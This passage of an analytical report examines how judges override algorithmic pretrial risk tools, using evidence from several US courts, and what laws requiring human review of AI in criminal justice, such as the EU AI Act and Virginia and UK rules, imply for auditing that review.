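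The experiments by Ozer and colleagues do not clearly support reverse cover either. On average, people did not blame a judge significantly more for rejecting the algorithm's advice than for following it. When the judge rejected the advice, participants who most trusted experts in general assigned about 33 percent more blame than those who trusted them least. Only participants with the highest levels of trust blamed this judge more than a judge who had decided alone, and most participants were below that level. Many apparently thought it reasonable for a judge to reject the advice.

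Judges' behaviour supports the idea that a detention recommendation exposes a judge who releases to more blame, and supports it better than these opinions do. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates dropped at the score where the recommendation changed to detention, and Angelova and colleagues found that judges followed detention recommendations more closely just before an election. An opponent needs to persuade only some voters, and a headline about an ignored warning may reach those most likely to care.

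Kentucky's law could not produce this effect because it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Where a tool also recommends detention, lowering the cut-off by one point could make judges stricter with the defendants who newly fall above it, even though their predicted risk would not have changed.

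## Would decisions be better if judges overrode less?

Decisions would probably be better in some courts if judges overrode less. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city could have released just as many people, with less pretrial misconduct, by following the tool's ranking of defendants. But in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not measurably improve their decisions, and always following its recommendations would have led them to impose unnecessary money bail more often. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared judges with the tool in different ways.

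### The missing outcomes

To judge whether an override was a mistake, we need to know what the defendant would do if released. After a lenient override, court records show what the defendant did. When a harsh override puts someone in jail, nobody learns what they would have done. This hides needless detention from the public and also makes overrides hard for researchers to evaluate, which they call the selective labels problem.

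Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people and the judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 who are released, eight miss court or get arrested again, a rate of 10 percent. Releasing all 100 would have produced a higher rate if the judge was good at picking out the riskiest people, and the same rate or a lower one if not. The records can't show which is true, because the 20 were never released.

Angelova and colleagues first assumed that every detained defendant in the mid-Atlantic city would have behaved if released, and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on the assumption.

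The researchers used the way the court assigns cases to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. The court runs day and night with about 60 judges in rotation, so among people arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines who gets a strict judge and who gets a lenient one. If a lenient judge releases 98 percent of defendants, the misconduct rate among those released must be close to the rate for all the defendants that judge sees. Because chance assigned the cases, it is also roughly the rate a strict judge's defendants would have had if all of them had been released.

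No judge releases every defendant, so Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people released, fitted a line and extended it to a 100 percent release rate. They then repeated this for smaller groups. For example, to estimate the misconduct rate if the tool released the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest scores, they looked only at those defendants and extended the line to the point where all of them are released. The line hardly needs extending at the lower scores, because there was usually at least one judge who released every such defendant they saw.

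### Judges against the tool

The study compares each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the tool would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct therefore reflects how well the judge chooses whom to release, not how strict the judge is.

In their 2025 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges released people who committed misconduct at a higher rate than the people the tool would have released. The other 10 percent did better than the tool. On average, judges' departures from the tool's ranking raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

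An estimated 69 percent of the judges did worse than chance, meaning that their misconduct rate was higher than if they had released people by lottery. A lottery would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7 percent at any release rate, because the people released would resemble defendants as a whole. The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all of the judges.

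It is odd that experienced judges could do worse than a lottery. Random errors alone would at most make a judge as bad as a lottery. To do worse, a judge has to consistently favour riskier defendants, perhaps by being strict with people who have no telephone number and more lenient with people whose files contain real warning signs.

The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds under different assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The figure was 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

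The tool is a simple points system. A machine-learning model trained on the same facts did slightly better, lowering misconduct by another 0.4 percentage points, and 95 percent of judges did worse than that model.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues found that high-skill judges overrode the tool's recommendations about as often as low-skill judges, and at similar risk scores. They counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90 percent chance that the judge did worse than the tool, so the group probably includes some who did not beat it. Compared with the tool at the same release rate, the high-skill group had 1.5 points less misconduct and the low-skill group had 3.5 points more.

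To find out why the groups differed, the researchers built a model of each group that predicted, from the same facts the tool uses, whether its judges would release someone. If the judges had always followed these predictions, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's. In reality, the high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. Information outside the score apparently improved the high-skill judges' decisions, while the same kind of information made the low-skill judges' decisions worse.

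At the same risk score, low-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to set money bail. High-skill judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision, 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with particular people. In a survey about setting money bail, low-skill judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

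The better judges may owe some of their results to these orders rather than to better forecasting. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct even without predicting it better. A judge can also order treatment while following a recommendation to release, so some of what the better judges do well may not require an override.

Skill had no detectable relationship with a judge's years of experience, sex, race, party, law degree or past career as a prosecutor, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Among equally risky defendants, about a third of judges had a smaller racial gap in release than the tool would have had. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

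### Do judges detain too many people?

A comparison at a fixed release rate cannot show whether judges jail too many people. A judge who releases 70 percent of defendants and one who releases 95 percent could be equally good at choosing whom to release. Whether either is too strict depends on how much misconduct we would accept to keep someone out of jail. The 90 percent figure is therefore evidence that judges choose badly, but not that they jail too many people.

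The same estimates do make it possible to compare different release rates, though, with some arithmetic.

| Policy in the mid-Atlantic city | Released, per 100 defendants | Misconduct rate among those released | People with misconduct, per 100 defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 83 | 15.9% | 13.2 |
| Always follow the tool's recommendation | 85 | 13.8% | 11.7 |
| Release everyone | 100 | 14.7% | 14.7 |

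Following every recommendation would have freed about two more people per 100 and reduced the number with misconduct by about 1.5. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would also have produced a lower misconduct rate than the judges' decisions did. That rate is misleading, because with 17 more people free per 100, the number with misconduct would have risen by about 1.5. But the increase is small, and implies that only about 9 percent of the people the judges detained would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with 16 percent of the people they released.

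The 9 percent figure is imprecise. The estimate for releasing everyone has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points for the small group in jail. The jailed defendants could therefore have been somewhat riskier than the others, as we would hope, but it would be surprising if they were much riskier.

Angelova and colleagues also put prices on these alternatives. Choosing better whom to detain, at the same release rate, would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain about $58 million in earnings and government benefits. On these figures, a city would gain far more by detaining fewer people than by choosing better. But the researchers used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, so they priced all violence against people as assault, which anyone mainly worried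 about a rare killing would reasonably reject.

In a 2024 RAND study, Anwar and colleagues found that judges who often followed recommendations to release freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. The recidivism rate did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. They conclude that if the stricter judges followed the tool more often, they could release more people without affecting public safety.

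The measure covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people who went to jail, so it largely avoids the problem of missing outcomes. If detention prevented many crimes and caused none, the strict judges' defendants should have had a lower recidivism rate. Since they did not, either the extra people in jail posed little danger or their time in jail led to about as much later crime as it prevented.

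According to Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, RAND used descriptive statistics and regressions on records of release hearings, not an experiment. The comparison is therefore fair only if both groups of judges heard similar cases. They may not have, because how often judges follow the tool varies by district, and districts can differ in crime and policing.

The study also can't separate the effect of following the tool from the effect of leniency, because a judge who follows most recommendations to release is, almost by definition, a lenient judge. RAND's result is good evidence that leniency toward defendants with a release recommendation does little harm, but a lenient judge who never looked at the score might have done just as well. Nor does the result give judges a reason to follow recommendations to detain.

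### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County avoided most of these doubts by randomising. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, describes it as apparently the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who hold first hearings there received the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly selected half of cases.

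Showing commissioners the PSA changed some of their decisions but did not significantly change any measured outcome. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners moved modestly toward the tool's recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, for example, the share released without money bail fell from 58 to 45 percent when the commissioner could see the score. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. Across all defendants, 28 percent of the group with the PSA had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent of the group without it, a difference small enough to be chance. There was also no significant change in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial disparities.

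Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect, since the researchers estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even a perfect forecast could have done little good.

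Even with no overall change, decisions could have improved for some defendants and worsened for others. Ben-Michael and colleagues test for this in the latest published analysis, which appeared in the journal *PNAS* in September 2025. It covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, so its results are interim.

The study counts two kinds of error. One is releasing someone without money bail who is then arrested again, which the records show. The other is setting money bail for someone who would not have been arrested again without it, which the records can't show. The trial makes it possible to compare the numbers of these unseen errors without knowing either number.

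Some unknown number, N, of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Random selection makes N about the same in both halves of the trial. Without the tool, commissioners release 55 of these people without bail and set needless bail for the other N − 55. With the tool, they release 57 and set needless bail for N − 57. Commissioners who see the tool therefore set needless bail for two fewer people in every 100 defendants, whatever N is.

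In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error. Commissioners also did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the wider literature, which concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless money bail than the commissioners imposed. No case in the trial was decided by the tool alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how often this error would have occurred, but the whole range was above the commissioners' rate. The researchers found no clear difference between the tool and the commissioners in how often someone would have been released and then arrested again.

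Whether the commissioners made better decisions than the tool overall depends on the weight given to each error. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the commissioners did better if a needless bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, including when the two errors are equally bad or the new arrest is worse, the trial doesn't show which did better. The researchers did not find the tool better at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

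They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, and asked it to decide. It too set more needless bail than the commissioners. This is a reason to test chatbots before letting them make bail decisions, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

### Why the two places give different answers

In the mid-Atlantic city the tool did better than most judges, while in Dane County it did no better than the commissioners and was worse in one respect. Much of the conflict comes from how the studies compared the tool with human decisions. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cut-off so that it released as many people as each judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as they stood, which in Dane County were stricter than the commissioners' decisions.

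In an October 2024 version of the Ben-Michael and colleagues paper, commissioners who could not see the PSA set money bail in 25 percent of cases, while the PSA would have recommended it in about 36 percent. Only a quarter of defendants in the trial had a new arrest, so most of the extra bail orders would probably have been needless even if the PSA ranked people as well as the commissioners did. For violent arrests, the PSA's overall error rate was significantly higher than the commissioners', as we would expect of any rule that sets bail more often when only 5 percent of defendants have such an arrest.

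A fairer test of skill would lower the PSA's bail rate to 25 percent and compare it with the commissioners again. The PSA might then do considerably better. The Dane County result is mainly evidence against the county's policy on when to recommend bail, much as Kentucky's results depended on where its legislature set the cut-off.

Differences between the places probably matter too. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from local cases and has updated it several times, and its scores predict misconduct nearly as well as a more complex model. The PSA is a national tool that seems to have worked poorly in Dane County. Commissioners there may also have learned something useful from seeing defendants before deciding, which the city's judges generally did not do.

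Even in Dane County, the tool may have improved decisions about a few defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a simple rule for when to show commissioners the PSA. They found that the PSA helped only when the scores for missing court and new arrest were both fairly high and the defendant was also flagged for risk of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

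### Errors in both directions in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that it could have cut pretrial misconduct by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no more misconduct. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then missed court. Judges had also jailed many people with much lower predicted risk.

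The Crime Lab's test for telling judges' mistakes from their preferences gives a more cautious estimate from the same data. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. At least five of these judges (20 percent) made systematic mistakes about who would miss court.

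The other 20 judges may still have predicted poorly, because the test gives judges the benefit of the doubt about their preferences and any extra information they had. A judge who did worse than an algorithm could easily pass, which is why the figure is so far below the 90 percent in the mid-Atlantic city.

The judges who failed the test reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose one defendant has a 10 percent chance of missing court and another has a 50 percent chance, but the judge sees them as 25 and 35 percent. If the judge sets bail for anyone above 30 percent, only the riskier defendant has to post it, and both decisions may look sensible. But if something else about the case, such as a tidy appearance or an alarming police report, shifts the judge's estimate by 10 points, the judge can easily make the opposite decision.

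Fear of blame alone would not produce this pattern. A judge who predicts risk well but fears a bad release will set bail at a lower level of risk, but will still release the safest people and hold the riskiest. Such a judge should be least willing to release people from the riskiest 1 percent. However, the New York studies concern missed court dates, which might not worry a judge who fears only violent crime.

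Rambachan and Ludwig calculate that a statistical rule would do at least as well as the mistaken judges it replaced, for a range of views about how bad jail is compared with a missed court date. Their data end in 2013, six years before New York changed its bail law. But Goh and colleagues found double-counting of criminal records from 2021 to 2023, so one likely source of error has persisted. RAND's researchers also found that judges often penalised criminal history more than the tool did.

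### Is the tool a fair standard?

All of these studies judge a decision by whether it correctly predicts a missed court date or an arrest. Critics object to that standard, and some of their objections would change which overrides count as mistakes.

An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. Suppose 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods use drugs, but police arrest ten of them in one neighbourhood and two in the other. A tool trained on these arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier. A researcher who checks the tool against later arrests will conclude that the tool was right and that a judge who treated both groups alike was wrong. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* describes the tools as "laden with measurement errors", and such errors are hard to detect because arrests are used both to build the tool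 and to test it.

The objection about biased arrest data is serious for drug offences and for comparisons between racial groups. It has less force for missed court dates, which don't depend on how heavily police patrol a neighbourhood. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool even when only missed court dates were counted, so biased arrest data cannot easily explain the whole result.

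The tools also don't account for how detention affects the defendant. A judge who can release only one of two defendants might reasonably choose a mother with a 20 percent risk of misconduct, who would lose her job and perhaps her children in jail, over a man with a 15 percent risk and nobody depending on him. Measured against the tool, that choice is a mistake. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law in the mid-Atlantic city directs judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That is a good reason to say judges are failing at their legal task, but a weaker reason to think people would be better off if they succeeded.

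A related problem affects the Dane County results. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a bail order as correct if the defendant would have been arrested again if released without bail, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. They acknowledge this as a limitation. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail changes the behavior of only 5 percent of defendants, most of the "correct" orders did nothing except take someone's money or keep a defendant in jail. A commissioner who rarely set bail might then be making better decisions than these error rates suggest.

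The most basic objection is that courts should not jail people for what they might do. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool predicts fairly well, about seven in ten people released against a recommendation to detain neither missed court nor had a new arrest, and nobody can tell in advance who those people will be. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted detention for dangerousness in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), but the federal law in that case required a full hearing, with a lawyer and strong evidence. Few of the hearings in these studies come close to that. Advancing Pretrial, which promotes the PSA, also says that courts should limit detention and order it only after a hearing with full legal protections.

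This objection applies to a judge's hunch as much as to a score, so it gives little reason to prefer judges to tools. But it makes whether an override is harsher or more lenient than the tool's recommendation matter more than whether it is accurate. Someone who thinks courts should almost never jail people based on a forecast would want judges to stop making harsh overrides and keep making lenient ones, even if the lenient ones led to somewhat more missed court dates and arrests.

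## What does this imply for human review of AI in criminal justice?

Giving a human the final decision does not guarantee that they will correct the system's mistakes. Judges in Kentucky and Utah could reject any recommendation, and they mostly kept setting bail as they had before. New rules in Europe, Britain and the United States require human involvement in decisions like these, but do little to address the pressures on the person involved. Pretrial practice offers some evidence about how to do better, and the most promising design removes the easiest cases from human review.

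### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems qualify. Its examples include tools that estimate the risk of reoffending for criminal courts, police, probation officers and prisons. A checklist that an officer scores by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

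Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system's provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for criminal justice systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), systems already on the market get a grace period, which ends in August 2030 for those that public authorities use. A court that installs a risk tool in 2027 could therefore use it without the oversight duty until August 2030, provided the design does not change significantly.

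Article 14 of the AI Act gives reviewers the power to override but does not address what happens to them if they use it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also note that the company providing the system must make reviewers aware of this bias, although its causes include workload, training and accountability for outcomes, which depend largely on the organisation using the system. The provider also has no say in how judges keep their jobs. Laux and Ruschemeier add that measures against over-reliance could lead reviewers to discount a system too heavily. A warning against over-reliance would have been irrelevant to the typical Kentucky judge, who already overrode most recommendations to release.

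The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, and allows none "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Defendants can challenge a tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. An earlier bill in the Virginia General Assembly defined human oversight as a qualified person reviewing and approving the tool's output, but the final law has no such definition. Cliff Hayes, the delegate who introduced the law, told WVTF that it was meant to prevent over-reliance on AI (*State legislators wrestled with AI this session*, 2025). In Virginia's pretrial study of 2013 and 2014, however, judges rejected 71 percent of officers' recommendations to release. The new law would not have changed those decisions, because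 a human made all of them.

Britain's rules on automated decisions in law enforcement changed on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, explains in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* that agencies can now make these decisions in more circumstances. The amended *Data Protection Act 2018* treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". When such a decision seriously harms someone's interests, the authority must inform the person, let them contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The authority can skip those steps to protect an investigation, for example, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

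The Act does not spell out what makes involvement meaningful, although ministers can do so by regulation. The ICO came closest to addressing reviewers' incentives in guidance on general data protection law. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted reviewers to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding a system, and it wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system. An employer can promise not to discipline reviewers for overrides, but it cannot promise that voters or newspapers will not blame them. The ICO's newer draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), does not cover law enforcement.

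An April 2025 White House memo gave US federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The list in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* includes human oversight and accountability, but does not specify whether a reviewer should be held accountable for both mistaken releases and mistaken detentions. Agencies can waive the requirements. The memo could apply to an agency such as ICE, but it does not bind the courts.

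According to Legilist's *S 10349*, a New York bill that was in committee in May 2026 would bar the state's corrections department from using AI in parole decisions. Such a ban would avoid the problem of human review.

### When the reviewer pays for only one kind of mistake

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and detaining 20. If released, 8 of the 80 would commit misconduct, and 12 of the 20 would not. A reviewer who cared equally about both kinds of mistake would look for errors in both groups.

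A reviewer who expects blame only for bad releases has no reason to reconsider a recommendation to detain, so the 12 people detained needlessly stay in jail. The reviewer also detains 16 worrying people among the 80 recommended for release, but only four of them would have committed misconduct. Mistaken releases fall from eight to four, while needless detentions rise from 12 to 24. Anyone who evaluated the court only by counting misconduct would conclude that human review had halved the errors.

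This argument depends on the reviewer's incentives, and the evidence that blame drives harsh overrides is incomplete. In Dane County, commissioners mostly corrected the tool toward release. But reviewers can face other consequences for one kind of mistake, such as complaints from prosecutors or extra paperwork, and these would still skew their corrections in one direction.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers could anticipate how reviewers will over- or undercorrect, and choose outputs that lead to the least harmful errors in the final decisions. For a court full of strict judges, the tool would recommend release more often than its designer thinks wise. The AI Act does not require this, and I expect it would work badly where judges differ as much as Kentucky's do, because lenient judges might follow the recommendations without correcting for the bias.

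### Green's critique and the replies

The best-known critique of human oversight rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight assigned to them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Under Green's proposal, before an agency adopted an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then review the case.

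Bail research supports much of the first point, because most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool. Dane County's commissioners are a partial exception.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that, besides catching errors, a human may be there to give reasons, treat the person with dignity or be answerable for the outcome. They want lawmakers to specify which of these roles the human is meant to fill. Laux (2023) accepts that human reviewers are unreliable, but distinguishes incompetence from harmful incentives and proposes institutional checks on reviewers. That distinction matters in bail because training could help a judge who misjudges risk, but would do little for one who judges it well and fears criticism in the press.

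Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving a reviewer relied too much on a system requires knowing the right decision, and often nobody does. A single decision cannot establish a bias, although a long record might. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that the organisations using a system share responsibility with its provider.

If human review is meant to reduce errors, somebody still has to check that it does, which requires the evidence that Green demands. A court can justify review on grounds of dignity without showing that it improves predictions.

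### What a human reviewer can add

A defendant can tell a judge that the record belongs to someone else, or that he missed court because he was in hospital, and the judge has to listen and can change the decision. This is a strong reason to keep a human in charge of detention, even if the human predicts no better than the tool. It gives little support to the Kentucky telephone call, where the defendant could not speak to the person deciding.

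People also know things that a checklist leaves out. In the Kentucky example, a judge who heard why the officer could not verify the shoplifter's address could reasonably disregard the two points the tool assigned for that. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention expressions of remorse as another fact that a judge can observe but a tool cannot, though remorse may not predict anything.

The minority of judges in the mid-Atlantic city who did better than the tool seem to have used such information well. It might be possible to learn from them or give them more discretion. But a rule that gives every judge the same discretion also gives it to those who use it badly, who were the large majority in that city.

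### Designs that courts have tried

Courts can show the judge a score alone or attach a recommendation to it. Kentucky began with scores alone, and judges became more lenient when the law added a recommendation to release. The trials in Dane County and Utah showed judges the score and recommendation together, so they cannot separate the two effects. Virginia's sentencing judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a warning and become harsher toward those defendants, whereas Kentucky's judges treated high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, much as before. Nobody knows why the two states differed. A county could try Kentucky's approach of recommending release but never detention, and it should track what happens to defendants who get no recommendation.

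Kentucky required judges to give a reason for an override, but the reason could be two words long. The median judge there followed recommendations about as rarely as the median sentencing judge in Virginia, who did not have to give a reason. The decisions are too different for a fair comparison, but there is no sign here that Kentucky's requirement achieved much. A stricter rule might ask judges to name a relevant fact that the score had not already counted. That would at least expose the double-counting of criminal records found in New York.

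Which decision officials must explain probably matters as much as how long the explanation must be. North Carolina now requires officials to explain in writing why they released certain defendants, which makes release more work and creates a document that can be quoted later. A court that wanted fewer needless detentions would instead require an explanation when a judge detained someone despite a recommendation to release. Researchers have not compared the two requirements.

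Officers in the mid-Atlantic city needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. They seldom overrode it, but when they did, it was nearly always toward detention. Requiring approval may therefore reduce overrides without changing their direction, since the supervisor has much the same reasons to be cautious. Judges have no such supervisors, and giving them one would threaten their independence. New Jersey's detention hearings are another way to make detention harder to order than release, though nobody has isolated their effect on the jail population.

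The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires two people to separately verify certain remote biometric identifications, such as a face recognised at a distance, before anyone acts on them. National or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border control where it would be disproportionate.

Kentucky went furthest in 2017, when it made release automatic for low- and moderate-risk defendants facing minor charges. Albright's *No Money Bail, No Problems?* finds that money bail fell steeply for eligible defendants. Detention fell by much less, because many such defendants had paid bail to get out before the change. More defendants missed court, which text-message reminders might reduce, but new arrests did not clearly rise. Harris County has since adopted a similar rule for most misdemeanors.

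This is the most promising design for the lowest-risk defendants, because no individual has to risk a career by choosing to release each one. It is unclear how far it could extend to more serious charges, or whether it would survive a notorious killing by someone released under it. The blame would presumably fall on the legislature or the court system, which could respond by abolishing the rule.

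Laws that require a human decision can prevent automatic release. Virginia's 2025 law might do so, since the responsible official must make each decision. Britain's approach seems better because its safeguards apply only to automated decisions with an adverse effect, so they would not prevent automatic release but would still apply to automatic detention.

DeMichele and colleagues recommend feedback loops between researchers and judges, but none of the main studies of overrides has tested one. The content of the feedback would matter a lot. News of another defendant's violent arrest, which is a kind of feedback, made judges in the mid-Atlantic city briefly harsher with no detectable benefit. Better feedback would show a judge how everyone released in a year had behaved, and how defendants like those the judge detained had behaved when another judge released them.

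The last option is to publish figures on both harsh and lenient overrides. In Albright's model, the example judge sets bail above a 5 percent risk. If published figures on needless detention doubled the blame for detaining someone, that threshold would rise to 10 percent. But publicity could also lead to more detention. The mid-Atlantic city's judges followed detention recommendations more closely before an election, and that effect might grow if an opponent had a list of their lenient overrides. Goh and colleagues have published figures for New York City, but there is no evidence yet on whether judges changed their decisions in response. A cautious court could first show each judge their own figures privately, alongside averages for colleagues who hear similar cases.

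### What an auditor should measure

The rate at which reviewers override a system is, on its own, a nearly useless measure of the quality of their review. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges who chose well overrode the tool about as often as judges who chose badly. An auditor might still begin with the override rate, and Britain's regulator suggested a similar check when it asked organisations to flag routine agreement.

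A low override rate can mean that the reviewer checks every case and finds the system right, that the reviewer never checks, or that local officials wrote the recommendations to match what judges were already doing. In Virginia, judges and pretrial officers mostly agreed because both usually opposed release. A high override rate does not prove that judges are exercising independent judgment either. Judges who often reject the recommendation may be following local custom, as Utah's seem to have done, or doing whatever the prosecutor asks.

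The invented example below compares two judges who each heard 1,000 similar cases. For each judge, the tool recommended release in 800 cases and detention in 200. Both judges overrode it in 12 percent of their cases.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh overrides | 112 of 800 (14%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Lenient overrides | 8 of 200 (4%) | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| Share of decisions that differ from the recommendation when the judge cannot see it | 13% | 20% |
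| Estimated misconduct if the people in the first row had gone free (12% for all release recommendations) | 12% | 30% |
| Actual misconduct by people in the second row (estimated at 30% for all detention recommendations) | Too few to tell | 14% |

Judges A and B override the tool at the same rate, but that rate doesn't show how their decisions differ. Judge A barely responds to the tool, and the people A detains against its advice are no riskier than the people it recommends releasing. A jailed about 99 people who would have caused no trouble to prevent misconduct by 13. Judge B jailed about 34 such people to prevent misconduct by 14, and also picked out relatively safe people among those the tool recommended detaining.

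The first two rows need only ordinary court records, if the court records money bail separately and notes whether each recommendation came from the tool or an officer. For the third row, the court would have to hide the recommendation in a random share of cases, as Dane County and Utah did. The fourth row is the hardest because it needs an estimate like the one Angelova and colleagues made for jailed defendants in the mid-Atlantic city. Such an estimate takes thousands of cases, so a small county could probably make one only for its judges as a group.

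An auditor should also compare rates over time, especially around elections and after highly publicised crimes. Automatic release complicates those comparisons. Suppose a judge overrides 20 of 100 release recommendations, but only two of those overrides are among the 40 easiest cases. If the court starts releasing those 40 people automatically, the judge overrides 18 of the remaining 60. The harsh override rate rises from 20 to 30 percent even though the judge decides each case the same way.

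### Beyond the checklist

Almost everything known about overrides comes from studies of simple scoring systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world case of advanced machine learning being used to predict individual crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether such models predict crime better than older methods, perhaps because a short list of facts about age and criminal history contains few complicated patterns.

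Other uses of AI are spreading faster. An American Bar Association article (2026) describes prosecutors using AI to summarise large amounts of digital evidence, and defence lawyers receiving files that AI has already filtered. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes two federal judges who use AI to search case records, summarise testimony or draft questions for hearings. Both judges refuse to use it to decide bail or custody.

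The findings about incentives should apply best to parole and probation. A parole board's mistaken releases are as visible as a bail judge's, and its needless detentions are as hard to prove. A more accurate model would not change that. Probation officers face a similar choice when software flags someone they supervise, because if they ignore the flag, a written warning stays on file. These are inferences from findings about bail, though, and parole boards have more time and fuller records than a bail judge who has two minutes to decide.

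The findings apply less well to systems that write. A Kentucky judge could reject a recommendation with two words over the phone, but a judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft ruling has to rewrite it. The extra work makes over-reliance more likely, so the AI Act's warning about automation bias may apply better to drafting software than to risk scores. Unlike a checklist, a draft also contains arguments, which could persuade a judge even if they are unsound. The European Commission's draft guidelines classify software that drafts judgments as high-risk.

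A draft or a summary is also much harder to audit. Court records show whether a released defendant returned to court, but no comparable record shows whether a legal argument was right. If a summary leaves out a fact, a reviewer who reads only the summary can't correct the omission. An auditor could instead give some reviewers the full file and others the summary, then compare their decisions.

AI may have its greatest effect before the judge receives anything to review. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt software that collects and sorts prior convictions and probation reports for a case file, on the ground that this work is only preparatory. But a risk score depends on those records. If such software wrongly added one old felony conviction to the Kentucky shoplifter's record, his score would rise from 13 to 14, and he would no longer be recommended for release.
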